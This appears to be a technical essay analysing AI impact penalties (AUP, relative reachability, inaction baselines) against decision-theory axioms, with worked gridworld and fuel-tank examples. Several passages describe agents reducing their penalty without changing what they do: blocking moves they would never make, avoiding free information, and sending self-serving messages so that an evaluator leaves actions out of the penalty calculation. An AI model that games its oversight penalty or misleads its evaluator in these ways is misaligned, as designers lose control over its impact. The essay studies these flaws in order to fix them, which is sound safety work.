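Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest.

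The robot in the room with the vase passes this test. With relative reachability, the stepwise baseline and λ = 5, going round is worth 7.29 and going straight through is worth 6.73, a gap of 0.56. If the robot first waits one step, the values fall to 6.56 and 6.05, and the gap falls to 0.51, which is 0.9 times the old one. The gap shrinks in this way because the task reward and the penalty share a discount factor. Silviu Pitis has studied objectives whose parts have different discount factors.

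Coherence also depends on the designers subtracting a penalty rather than limiting damage. Suppose they tell the robot to maximise its task reward while breaking no more than half a vase on average. Going round is worth 7.29 and breaks nothing. Going through is worth 9 but breaks a whole vase, which the rule forbids, so the robot prefers to go round. Now add a coin flip in which tails means a power cut before the robot starts. Going through on heads breaks half a vase on average, which the rule allows, and is worth 4.5. Going round on heads is worth only 3.65, so the robot now prefers to go through. Adding the same chance of a power cut to both options has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained MDPs with an example of four histories, and show that continuity can fail as well.

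### Adding the baseline to the state

If the state describes only the room, the initial inaction baseline violates memorylessness and lacks the Markov property, both because the penalty depends on the time. In the vase rescue, the robot prefers to keep the vase whole before step 5 and to smash it afterwards. No reward that depends only on the room's state and the robot's action can produce both preferences.

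Adding the elapsed time to the state solves this. Holding the vase at step 2 and holding it at step 6 become different states, each with its own penalty. A room with 11 states then has 220 over a 20-step episode. The agent also needs to observe the step number. Turner and colleagues' agents do not, although their gridworld episodes end after at most 20 steps.

If the do-nothing world is random and the designers want to compare the agent with what would have happened on that particular occasion, the state must include the current baseline state as well as the actual one. Elapsed time alone does not determine that baseline. For the 11-state room, this makes 121 pairs. The agent's action affects only the actual half of each pair, and the next pair depends only on the current pair, the action and chance, so the process is Markov again.

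Bowling and colleagues describe the same repair for an agent penalised for variance in its total reward. Suppose chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1 and the variance is zero. With a weight on variance above 2, the agent prefers the second policy and gives up the second reward whenever it received the first, which resembles offsetting. It can follow this policy only if the state records the first reward.

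An agent with a memoryless ranking also keeps to its plans. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* proves that in a Markov world, provided every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. What the agent planned at the start for a given state is therefore still optimal when it reaches that state. The result does not settle whether the agent would benefit from restricting its options beforehand.

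### Haskell's result on history-dependent preferences

A larger state is harder to compute with, so it helps to know how little of the past it must include. William Haskell studies this question in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (July 2026). He considers a person who consumes some amount in each of a fixed number of periods, while an outside state, such as the market, changes at random. The person's tastes and attitude to risk may depend on everything that has happened so far.

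Haskell assumes six axioms about the ranking of pairs, each made up of a history and a plan for the future:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous.
- It is dynamically consistent.
- In the final period, it agrees with a given terminal value.
- More consumption now is better if the value of what follows stays the same.
- The ranking of risky futures does not depend on current consumption.

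He also needs a technical assumption, part of which is that every risky future has an equally good certain one. The value of a plan then has the form

$$U_t(h,f)=W_t\big(h,\,c,\,M_t(h,\tilde{u}_{t+1})\big)$$

where h is the history, f is the plan, c is current consumption and ũ lists the value of the future in each possible next state. M turns that list into a single number, and W combines the number with the value of consuming c now. The calculation starts in the last period and works backwards.

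Haskell then treats two histories as the same if they end in the same outside state, give every plan the same value, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. In one of his examples, a person judges consumption against a habit level, which moves part of the way towards each new amount consumed. Suppose the habit level starts at 4 and moves halfway each time. Consuming 2 and then 5 takes it to 3 and back to 4, while consuming 4 twice leaves it at 4. If the outside state is also the same, the person no longer needs to distinguish these two histories.

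He proves that the merged histories form the coarsest state on which the backward calculation still works for a given scale of utility. If the permitted amounts of consumption depend only on this state and meet some continuity conditions, the policy calculated from it does as well as any policy that uses the full history.

By the same reasoning, an agent with an impact penalty would need to keep only those facts about the counterfactual that affect later penalties. Once the baseline vase has broken, for example, the agent can forget when it broke. Elapsed time needs no extra memory in Haskell's setting, because each period already has its own W and M.

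The theorem takes dynamic consistency as an axiom, so it cannot show that impact penalties are dynamically consistent. It also does not establish expected utility, because M can be the lowest average over a range of probabilities, which can violate independence. Discounted expected utility is the special case in which M is an ordinary average.

Haskell's setting also differs from that of impact penalties in that his outside state changes by itself, whereas impact penalties exist because the agent changes its surroundings. He does let wealth and stocks of durable goods depend on past consumption, so a designer might treat the vase as a similar stock. But a robot's moves are not amounts of consumption, and it is hard to see what "more is better" would mean for them. AUP in a fixed MDP needs none of this, because ordinary backward recursion on R_AUP already works.

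### A lever that fills or drains the tank

In the case against coherence, the outcome is only the resulting state. Under this description, a broken vase receives a different score depending on whether the robot or a cat broke it. AUP has an additional problem with chance, because its formula averages over possible results and then compares the average with doing nothing. The following example is a calculation from the formula and does not come from Turner and colleagues.

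A fuel tank holds 20 litres. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for each litre in the tank at the end of the episode, and there is no discounting. The robot's task is to start an engine, which it can do in three ways. One valve adds 10 litres, another drains 10 litres, and a lever does one or the other with equal chance. The controls then lock, so the robot cannot change the level later.

The auxiliary value is 30 for the first valve and 10 for the second. For the lever it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, the same as for doing nothing. The penalties before scaling are

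$$|30-20|=10,\qquad |10-20|=10,\qquad |20-20|=0$$

The scaling term is 20. If starting the engine earns 1 and λ = 1, the net reward is 0.5 for each valve and 1 for the lever.

The robot is indifferent between the valves, so by independence an equal chance of filling or draining should be as good as draining for certain. The lever provides that equal chance, yet the robot strictly prefers it and would give up nearly half the task reward to use it. The robot could also toss its own coin to choose a valve. Each fuel level would be as likely as with the lever, but the average penalty would be 10. The value of a lottery over fuel levels therefore depends on whether the robot or the lever supplies the randomness.

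The cancellation occurs only when the possible results lie on both sides of the do-nothing value. A lever that added either 10 litres or 4 would have a penalty of 7, the average of the two. Adding more auxiliary rewards also reduces the effect. Suppose a second one pays 10 if the tank holds exactly 20 litres at the end. All three actions lose that reward, so the lever's penalty rises from zero to 10, while the other two actions now have penalties of 20 each.

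Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the deviation measure to the state that actually results. They also restate attainable utility in this form, so the two versions can be compared using the same auxiliary reward.

| Calculation of the penalty | Filling valve | Draining valve | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP: average the values, then compare | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compare each resulting state, then average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
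| The same, counting only losses | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Relative reachability works like the last row, but penalises lost access to states instead of lost litres. If draining the tank put 40% of states out of reach and filling it put none, the lever's expected penalty would be 0.2. In both of the lower rows, the lever's penalty is the average of the two valves' penalties, as independence requires. The failure therefore comes from where AUP's formula takes the average, not from attainable utility itself.

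Comparing resulting states is also difficult because the baseline may be random. Suppose the robot stands still, and the weather adds or removes 10 litres with equal chance. If the designers simulate the baseline with a separate draw of the weather, the actual and baseline tanks differ by 20 litres half the time, so the robot receives an average penalty of 10 for doing nothing. AUP gives it no penalty, since the average is 20 litres in both cases. If the designers can fix the random seed, both worlds have the same weather and the penalty for doing nothing disappears.

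A delay can also make the possible gain and loss cancel again. If the lever starts a timer and the tank is randomly filled or drained one step later, the tank still holds 20 litres in the next state and its average prospects are unchanged, so the attainable utility penalty is zero. On the following step, the stepwise baseline already includes the random change. Inaction forecasts detect the effect if the designers compare each possible result separately and then average the penalties, but not if they average the forecasts first.

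### Putting the action and the odds into the outcome

A defender of AUP can reply that "30 litres after pulling the lever" and "30 litres after opening a valve" are different outcomes. The lever's lottery is then no longer a mixture of what the two valves produce, so independence does not require the robot to value it as one. The ranking of whole histories satisfied the axioms in the same way, because a history records each action.

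The reply works within one environment, but one history can have different scores in two environments, as in the pressure mat example. Suppose the designers adjust the lever so that it fills the tank 60% of the time. The lever's auxiliary value rises to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22, and its penalty rises from 0 to 2, even when the tank ends with 30 litres as before. The outcome must therefore include the odds of the result that did not happen.

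Including the odds in the description of an outcome fits badly with the axioms, which require the agent to rank mixtures of outcomes in any proportions. Many of those mixtures make no sense, because an outcome such as "30 litres, after an equal chance of 10" cannot result from a lever that fills the tank 60% of the time. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by defining preferences over histories without reference to the environment, so the environment only limits which histories can occur. AUP violates that condition because the value of a history depends on the environment that produced it.

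An agent that is unsure about its environment can face this problem in a single episode. Suppose the lever either always fills the tank or always drains it, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. A label shows which is true, and reading it takes no time or resources. If the penalty is calculated from the robot's average beliefs, pulling the lever has a penalty of 0 before the robot reads the label and 10 afterwards, whatever the label shows. The robot therefore has a reason not to read it. An expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes do not depend on its beliefs never has a reason to avoid such information. The designers could remove the incentive by calculating the penalty separately for each possibility.

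### How finely may outcomes be described?

A construction from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* illustrates the worry that fine enough descriptions make any behaviour coherent. Any fixed policy that chooses one action in each state is optimal if the agent receives a reward of +1 for taking that action and −1 for not taking it. A robot that swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a fee each time, perfectly maximises such a reward. If the state includes the whole past, the construction covers any deterministic behaviour.

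AUP has a partial defence, because its designers write the formula before they see what the agent does. Given a model of the environment, they can use the formula to predict what the agent will do in states it has never visited and to rank the policies it rejects. The +1 and −1 reward only restates the policy used to construct it. AUP therefore maximises a definite utility function over histories within an environment. But if a robot that pays to go round in circles can also be described as maximising a utility function over histories, then fitting that description is weak evidence that an agent will avoid such behaviour.

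John Broome, who recommends putting the context of a choice into the outcome, raised the same worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) argues against the moderate Humean view that reason does not determine what people should want but does require their preferences to be consistent. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly.

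Maurice's preferences form a cycle unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. To keep such distinctions from making transitivity trivial, Broome adds the rule that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule requires that preferences themselves can be judged rational or irrational, which the moderate Humean denies.

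One reply is that decision theory applies only after someone has described everything that matters to the agent, and it provides no test of whether that description is a good one. The formula for an impact penalty specifies what matters to the agent, so on this view an AUP agent in a fixed environment is coherent. This doesn't settle whether designers should want an agent to care about such things.

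The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is inconsistent, because that depends on what the person is trying to do. In his example, a polite guest's choice depends on the menu: the guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but leaves it when it is the last one. These choices look inconsistent if the only outcomes are having an apple and not having one, but they make sense if the guest does not want to take the last apple.

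The reasons for the penalty matter under both Broome's rule and Sen's point. Designers have a reason to distinguish a vase that the robot broke from one that the cat would have broken anyway, because they want the robot to avoid causing damage without taking control of everything around it. The two broken vases can therefore count as different outcomes. A preference for the lever is harder to defend. The lever is certain to change the fuel level by 10 litres, just as the valves are, and designers who want the tank left alone have no reason to prefer it. By Broome's rule, each resulting fuel level is therefore the same outcome whichever control the robot used, so AUP violates independence. Comparing resulting states, with the same draw of chance for the baseline, removes this violation and still lets the robot's score distinguish its own damage from the cat's.

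## Would the agent pay to restrict its own future options?

An agent with an AUP penalty will sometimes give up reward to make certain moves unavailable to itself, even though it was never going to make them. Stuart Armstrong set out the argument in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (July 2020), which defines an agent as time-inconsistent between two moments if, at the earlier one, it would give up a positive amount of reward to constrain its choices at the later one. Such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, because it can lose reward to the environment and gain no advantage in return. Armstrong expects a well-designed agent to have no use for fewer options, except in game theory, where binding yourself can change what others do, and in anthropics, which is reasoning about one's own place among possible observers.

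This test is stricter than dynamic consistency, which only requires the agent to keep to its plans. A dieter might ask a friend to hide the biscuits because they expect to eat them otherwise. But a dieter who would have kept to the diet might also ask, because seeing the biscuits is unpleasant, and would fail this test despite being dynamically consistent.

### The blue button and the red button

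Armstrong's robot can move north, east, south or west on a grid, or do nothing (the no-op). It earns the task reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward, p, is for standing on a red button for the first time. When the robot is n steps from the red button, its auxiliary value is pγⁿ, so a move from n steps away to m steps away incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The example leaves out AUP's scaling term and in effect sets λ to 1.

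The robot starts eight moves from the blue button and seven from the red one. The short route to the blue button passes within three squares of the red button and ends seven squares from it. The long route takes 46 moves and leads the robot as far as 30 squares from the red button before it comes back to a distance of seven. The robot also has a free action, which uses up no turn and stops it from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. It can take this action and then walk the short route. Armstrong's totals are:

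$$\text{Short route} = r\gamma^{8}-2p(\gamma^{3}-\gamma^{7})$$

$$\text{Long route} = r\gamma^{46}-2p(\gamma^{7}-\gamma^{30})$$

$$\text{Block, then short route} = r\gamma^{8}-p(\gamma^{7}-\gamma^{n+3})$$

The reward on the short route arrives after eight moves, so its discounted value is rγ⁸. As the robot approaches the red button, the auxiliary value rises from pγ⁷ to pγ³. It rises on each of the four moves, so the intermediate values cancel and the penalties add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷). As the robot moves away, the value falls by the same amount, which doubles the total because AUP counts losses as well as gains. The long route's penalty has the same form, except that the robot first moves away from the red button and then returns.

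With the block in place, the robot's fastest way to the red button is to walk to the square three north of it, wait until the block expires and then move south three times. This takes n + 3 turns instead of seven, and the penalty for the block is the resulting drop in auxiliary value. Walking along the short route then incurs no penalty. From any square on that route, the robot would have to wait for the block to end before going south, so a step nearer or further doesn't change when it could reach the button.

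Armstrong claims that the block beats both routes, and that it also beats standing still if r is greater than p/γ. The condition for standing still is correct, because it makes rγ⁸ larger than pγ⁷, which is more than the block can cost. The block also beats the long route if γ is below about 0.97, though a long enough block can lose to it when γ is closer to 1. It beats the short route only when

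$$2\gamma^{3}-3\gamma^{7}+\gamma^{n+3}>0$$

If γ is below about 0.90, this holds however long the block lasts. Closer to 1, it depends on n.

Armstrong's totals also discount the reward but not the penalties, whereas an agent that maximises the discounted sum of R_AUP discounts both. The table recalculates the example for r = 2 and p = 1, with each penalty discounted from the turn on which the robot acts. The last row adds a much shorter block than any Armstrong considers. It assumes that the short route is a straight line whose midpoint is three squares north of the red button, which fits the distances he gives.

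| Option | γ = 0.8, penalties undiscounted | γ = 0.8, penalties discounted | γ = 0.99, penalties undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | −0.27 | 0.03 | 1.77 |
| Long route | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.87 |
| Block for 31 turns, then short route | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Block for 6 turns, then short route | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.80 |

At γ = 0.8, the 31-turn block is better than either route by both methods. With discounted penalties, the robot's best choice without a block is worth 0.03, so it would give up as much as about 0.10 to have the block. At γ = 0.99, the short route is better than the 31-turn block, whether or not the penalties are discounted. A patient robot still places a high value on a red button seven turns away, so it loses 0.22 by putting the button off to 34 turns but only 0.08 by walking past it.

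The six-turn block is the better choice even at γ = 0.99. It delays the earliest arrival at the red button from seven turns to nine, which lowers the discounted reward by about 0.02. The robot then walks without penalty until the last three moves, whose penalties total about 0.03. Whether the robot restricts itself therefore depends on the discount factor and the available block lengths.

### Moves the robot would never make

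The robot walks the same squares with or without the block, and it never moves south. An agent that restricts its future self usually wants to prevent something that its future self would do. As Armstrong points out, this robot has no interest in the red button and restricts only its counterfactual actions. The southward moves matter because the penalty depends on how soon the robot could reach the red button if it tried.

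He extends the argument to the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. Under both, the counterfactual robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the actual robot receives a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| on every step that leaves it n squares away. At γ = 0.8, the undiscounted penalties on the short route total 1.04, and the walk is worth −0.71. If the robot could keep the red button exactly seven turns away at little loss of reward, there would be no penalty and the walk would be worth 0.34.

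This extension depends on counting gains as impact. On the short route, the robot is never further from the red button than the counterfactual robot, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero from the start. Giving up moves can never increase what the robot can attain, so it cannot reduce a penalty that counts only losses against a fixed baseline, as long as the designers calculate the baseline value with every move available.

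Under the stepwise baseline, counting only losses removes the penalty for approaching the red button but keeps the penalty for leaving it. At γ = 0.8 with undiscounted penalties, the short route is then worth 0.03, and the 31-turn block is still better at 0.13. With discounted penalties, the short route is worth 0.24, more than either block, because the penalty for leaving comes late in the walk, while a block is penalized immediately.

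Relative reachability with γ_r = 1 gives the agent no reason to restrict its own options in a static, deterministic world. Temporarily blocking an option doesn't affect the measure, which ignores delay, and permanently blocking one can only make more states unreachable or make them unreachable sooner.

### Optimisation inside the penalty

The stepwise baseline resets on every turn, so it might seem to be the source of the trouble. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020), he compares this explanation with another, that the penalty includes an optimisation over the agent's own available actions. He concludes that the optimisation is responsible. He writes the penalty as

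$$f(\mu, A, s_t, s'_t)$$

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, s_t is the actual state and s′_t is the baseline state.

If the penalty does not depend on A, the set of actions available to the agent, then it is an ordinary reward that depends on at most the last two states and the time, whichever baseline the designers use. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward cannot gain by giving up actions, because every plan it could follow with fewer actions was already available to it.

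A penalty for each vase that is broken but would otherwise be whole does not depend on A, the set of available actions. It is the same for a robot that can move south and for one that cannot. AUP's action values and the Reach function in relative reachability depend on A because both use the best policy available to the agent. Removing an action from A can therefore change the score of plans that never use it, so a larger set is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as a smaller one.

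Armstrong describes a penalty that does not depend on the action set A as only "kinda" time-consistent, because a designer can describe the same restriction in two ways. If the robot blocks its southward moves, the designer can say that its action set shrinks from A to A without south, or that the action set stays the same and the robot enters a new state in which moving south has the same effect as the no-op. Under the second description, the robot passes the formal test because its action set never changes, but it still makes itself unable to go south, and for the same reason. Armstrong concludes that being a reward maximiser is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

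### Replies to Armstrong

A reply drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, notes that AUP's reward is Markovian, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. Armstrong's example is an exception because the restriction is outside the environment but still affects the penalty. If the designers move the restriction into the environment, the state has to record whether it is in force. The agent then maximises a single reward over the larger state and has no conflict with its future self. But the reward now depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which the reply says designers intuitively do not want.

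The reply answers the formal objection but not the practical one. When the state records the block, the robot's plan at the start is to block south and walk to the blue button. Halfway there, this is still its best plan, because removing the block would suddenly bring the red button closer and incur a large penalty. The robot is therefore consistent, but it still avoids most of the penalty through an action that doesn't change where it goes.

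A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* doubts that such free actions exist outside the MDP. If an agent can break its own legs, for example, a model that leaves this out is wrong about the environment, which is a separate fault from a wrong reward. The reader also argues that the result depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as if the agent had never restricted itself. Walking past the red button would then incur the same penalty as before, and the robot would have no reason to give up reward for the block.

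That solution has its own problem. An evaluator who ignores every restriction will also ignore real losses of ability, such as the broken legs. If the evaluator does take restrictions into account, it has to learn about them somehow, and the reader points out that the agent may then be able to send false or self-serving messages. For example, the agent could announce that it will always follow the policy with the smallest penalty that still achieves its goal. If the evaluator believes this and leaves all other actions out of the calculation, the agent avoids the penalty. In Armstrong's grid, a robot that persuaded the evaluator it would never go south would incur a single penalty of pγ⁷, or 0.21 at γ = 0.8, and none after that.

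One comment on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defends some of this behaviour. If reaching the main goal also makes the agent better at its auxiliary goals, the agent might accept a small loss to limit its later abilities, so that it gains power in one narrow respect instead of in general. Designers who worry about agents acquiring power may want that. The defence works when the restriction removes an ability that people have reason to fear and lasts for as long as the ability would be dangerous. The 31-turn block meets neither condition, because it removes an ability that the robot was not using, and once it expires the robot stands on the blue button, seven moves from the red one, just as it would have without the block.

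### Changing tastes

Economists have studied people who pay to limit their own choices since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz finds that a person who makes the best possible plan today will generally not follow it later if free to reconsider, even when everything turns out as expected. The exception, which Strotz calls the harmony case, is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate. For that person, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so the later decision confirms the earlier one.

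Suppose somebody values anything in the future at half its present worth, however distant it is. In year 0, this person is choosing between receiving 10 in year 1 and 15 in year 2. These are worth 5 and 7.5 to them now, so they plan to wait. In year 1, the 10 is available immediately and the 15 is still worth only 7.5, so they take the 10. If they foresee this in year 0, they would pay up to 2.5 for an account that locks the money away until year 2.

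Strotz calls this strategy precommitment. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. A person who cannot precommit can instead choose the best of the plans they will actually follow. Strotz thinks people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about the future and will also give something up to keep their options open. Armstrong's robot would have a similar reason to be cautious about precommitting if something might block the short route and force it to go south.

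An AUP agent belongs to the harmony case if the reward and the penalty share one discount factor. Armstrong's undiscounted penalties break this condition and produce a real preference reversal. Suppose γ = 0.8 and a robot has already walked two squares of the short route, with penalties of 0.49 still to come. From the start, the reward is worth 0.34, so carrying on from that square is worth −0.15 and the robot should stop there. From that square, the reward is only six moves away and worth 0.52, so carrying on is worth 0.04. If the penalties are discounted too, the two values become 0.13 and 0.21. The first is 0.64 times the second, which is the discount for two steps, so the robot's preference stays the same. But the robot would still give something up for the block, so a change of preference cannot explain why the block is attractive.

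In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) analyse Strotz's model and show that agents who correctly predict their own behaviour must satisfy the "irrelevance of redundant alternatives", meaning that removing an option they will not choose leaves them no better or worse off. The person with the savings account satisfies this condition because the account removes an option that he or she would have taken, whereas Armstrong's robot violates it because the robot would not have moved south anyway.

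### Options that carry a cost when nobody chooses them

An earlier model by the same two economists does allow an unchosen option to matter. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe somebody who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning, the person prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but knows that the hamburger will be tempting at lunch. The person can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or can go to one that serves both and resist the hamburger with some effort. The value of a menu A is

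$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

where u is the value of a meal when it is the only one on offer, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the meal with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one chosen.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 1, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If both are on the menu, the person chooses the vegetarian dish, since its u + v is 11 and the hamburger's is 9, but the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6. The person would pay up to 4 to have the hamburger removed, even though they would eat the vegetarian dish either way.

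By Armstrong's definition, this person is time-inconsistent. Gul and Pesendorfer say the person is not dynamically inconsistent, because their preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime. They prove that an agent values menus by this formula exactly when its ranking of menus satisfies four axioms. Three are the expected-utility axioms applied to menus, with completeness and transitivity counted as one. Under the fourth, Set Betweenness, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu with everything from both is no better than A and no worse than B.

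They also extend the ranking to pairs, each with a menu and the option chosen from it. They note in a footnote that the economist Mark Machina similarly removed the dynamic inconsistency of other preferences by defining them over a large enough space. Recording the block in the robot's state also removes the inconsistency, because "blue button, with south available" and "blue button, with south blocked" become different results, and the robot's ranking of them never changes.

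Observers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which model applies. If somebody puts money into an account that prevents early withdrawals, Strotz's explanation is that the person's later self would want to spend it. Gul and Pesendorfer's is that the person has the same preferences throughout and would be worse off with the temptation available. Both explanations fit the choice of account, but only the second fits a person who pays to remove an option they would have resisted anyway. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) points out that models of changing tastes do not allow for this. Armstrong's robot does much the same when it blocks a move it would never make.

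Their formula does not fit AUP exactly, because an unchosen option can also improve an AUP agent's score. Suppose the designers install a device that can take the robot to the red button from any square in one turn. The auxiliary value is then the same everywhere, so the short route incurs no penalty and is worth 0.34 at γ = 0.8. The robot never uses the device, but without it the same route is worth 0.03 with discounted penalties. Plans that use the device and never reach the blue button earn no task reward, so they are worth at most zero by themselves. Combining these plans with the ones available without the device gives a set worth more than either alone, which violates Set Betweenness.

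Violating Set Betweenness is weak evidence of irrationality. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that people may violate the axiom too, for example if temptations add up or vary at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in a paper accepted in 2008, argue that it excludes plausible and interesting kinds of temptation, and propose replacing it with weaker axioms. The AUP formula gives every set of options in a fixed environment a definite value, so the robot's ranking of these sets is still complete and transitive.

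The remaining inconsistency is therefore the one in Armstrong's definition, since the robot will give up reward to have fewer options. It does not plan one thing and later prefer another, provided that the reward and penalty share a discount factor and the state records the block. Designers still have good reason to object to this trade, because they added the penalty to influence what the robot does, and the robot reduces the penalty while doing the same thing.

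## Can its choices form a cycle, or flip when the default changes?

Armstrong's robot loses reward once, when it blocks moves it would never have made. An ordinary money pump requires cyclic preferences and takes a payment on every cycle. An impact penalty cannot produce cyclic preferences if the objective stays fixed and doing nothing leaves the agent with what it has. The agent's choices can still depend on how a trader packages an offer, and if doing nothing changes what the agent has, it may pay on every cycle. The proof and numerical examples are calculations from the penalty formulas, except where a source is named.

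In these trades, a robot judges each offer as if it were the last. Johan Gustafsson calls this myopic choice in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends the expected-utility axioms. Myopic agents are easy to exploit, so assuming myopia makes the test demanding.

### Why a fixed default rules out paid cycles

Suppose the robot holds x and a trader offers to swap it for y at a fee of f. Let u be the task utility of whatever the robot holds, and let d(y; x) be the deviation between taking y and keeping x. The robot accepts if

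$$u(y)-u(x)-\lambda\,d(y;x)-f>0$$

Refusing has a gain of zero. Turner and colleagues adopted the stepwise inaction baseline partly so that an agent would never be penalized for not acting.

Now suppose the robot accepts a series of swaps that leads from x₀ through x₁, x₂ and so on, back to xₙ = x₀. Its gains add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[u(x_{i+1})-u(x_i)\big]-\lambda\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}d(x_{i+1};x_i)-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}f_i$$

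The utility differences sum to zero, because each item's utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The penalties and fees are never negative, so the total gain is zero or less. But the robot accepted every swap, so every gain, and therefore the total, must be above zero. This is a contradiction, so no such series can exist. If any fee is positive, the proof also covers a robot that accepts swaps with a gain of exactly zero.

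For example, suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 6 and 8. Before penalties and fees, the robot gains 3 by going from A to C and would lose 3 by going back to A. Every swap it accepts raises its task utility by more than the fee, so no series of trades can leave it with less task utility, net of fees, than it started with.

The proof fails if the task reward depends on events instead of on what the robot has. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 50 each time it takes the vase off the belt and a penalty of 2 each time it moves the vase. A robot that plans two steps ahead will put the vase back so it can take it off again, for a net gain of 46 per lap, and will accept a fee of up to 46 per lap to do so. The proof also fails if the penalty can be negative. An agent that earned a bonus for every gain in ability, with no deduction for losses, could keep losing and regaining the same ability as long as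 the bonus exceeded the fee. Relative reachability and AUP avoid this second problem because their penalties are never negative.

Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty for holding an item does not depend on what the robot held before. Each item therefore has a single score, so the robot's choices again cannot form a cycle.

### Two small swaps or one large one

The robot can refuse every step towards something it would accept in a single swap. Let A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let every swap have a weighted penalty of 1.5. Swapping A for B has a net gain of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the robot refuses. It refuses to swap B for C for the same reason. But it accepts a direct swap of A for C, which has a net gain of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The unreachability measure produces this pattern if λ is 1.5 and the swaps are irreversible, since every swap then has the maximum deviation of 1.

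Planning ahead does not help the robot here, because the two small swaps together add only 2 in utility and have a penalty of 3. A trader who knows the formula can therefore decide whether the robot ends up with A or C by selling the upgrade in two parts or in one.

This inertia also makes the robot's refusals hard to interpret. It will swap neither A for B nor B for A, but it isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would accept a slightly better B and this robot still refuses a B worth 1.4. Gustafsson calls a relation that survives such small improvements a preferential gap, and an agent with one violates completeness. The robot only appears to have a gap. It strictly prefers keeping whichever option it holds, so its ranking is complete once the description of each option includes the default.

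AUP's scaling term can have the opposite effect, so that the robot accepts in two parts what it would refuse as a whole. Suppose its only auxiliary reward has an attainable value of 4 with A, 6 with B and 8 with C. These values are also the scaling terms. With λ = 1, the penalties are

$$A\to B:\ \tfrac{2}{4}=0.50,\qquad B\to C:\ \tfrac{2}{6}\approx 0.33,\qquad A\to C:\ \tfrac{4}{4}=1$$

If B adds 0.55 to the task utility and C adds another 0.35, the robot swaps A for B and then B for C, with net gains of 0.05 and about 0.02. But it refuses to swap A directly for C, because 0.9 − 1 is negative. The penalty for the second swap is smaller than for the first because the robot's auxiliary value has already grown, so the formula divides the same increase by a larger number.

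Splitting a loss of ability has the reverse effect. The table gives the total penalty for doubling the auxiliary value and for halving it.

| Auxiliary value | One step | Two equal steps | Very many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 up to 8 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| From 8 down to 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of 2. Spreading a larger increase over many steps reduces the penalty much more: a tenfold rise in auxiliary value has a penalty of 9 if it happens in one step, but only about 2.3 if it is spread over very many. The scaling term therefore weakens AUP's penalty on gains by giving an agent a reason to gain ability slowly.

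Designers can avoid this by dividing by one fixed number throughout the episode. In the example, a constant divisor of 4 raises the second penalty to 0.5, so the robot refuses the second swap. With a fixed divisor, splitting cannot lower the total in a static world, because the distance from 4 to 8 through any other value is at least 4. Inertia remains possible, but relative reachability with γ_r = 1 avoids both problems in a static, deterministic world because its penalties add up to the same total by every route.

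### When the default reverses the choice

Suppose a cleaning robot can follow one of two plans. Plan A leaves a hall's doors open and is worth 10, and plan B leaves them closed and is worth 9. In one building, the doors stay open unless somebody closes them. In another, an automatic closer shuts them at the end of the day. The penalty is 1 for the plan that matches the default and 3 for the other.

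| Plan | Task utility | Score if the doors would stay open | Score if the doors would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, doors open | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| B, doors closed | 9 | 6 | 8 |

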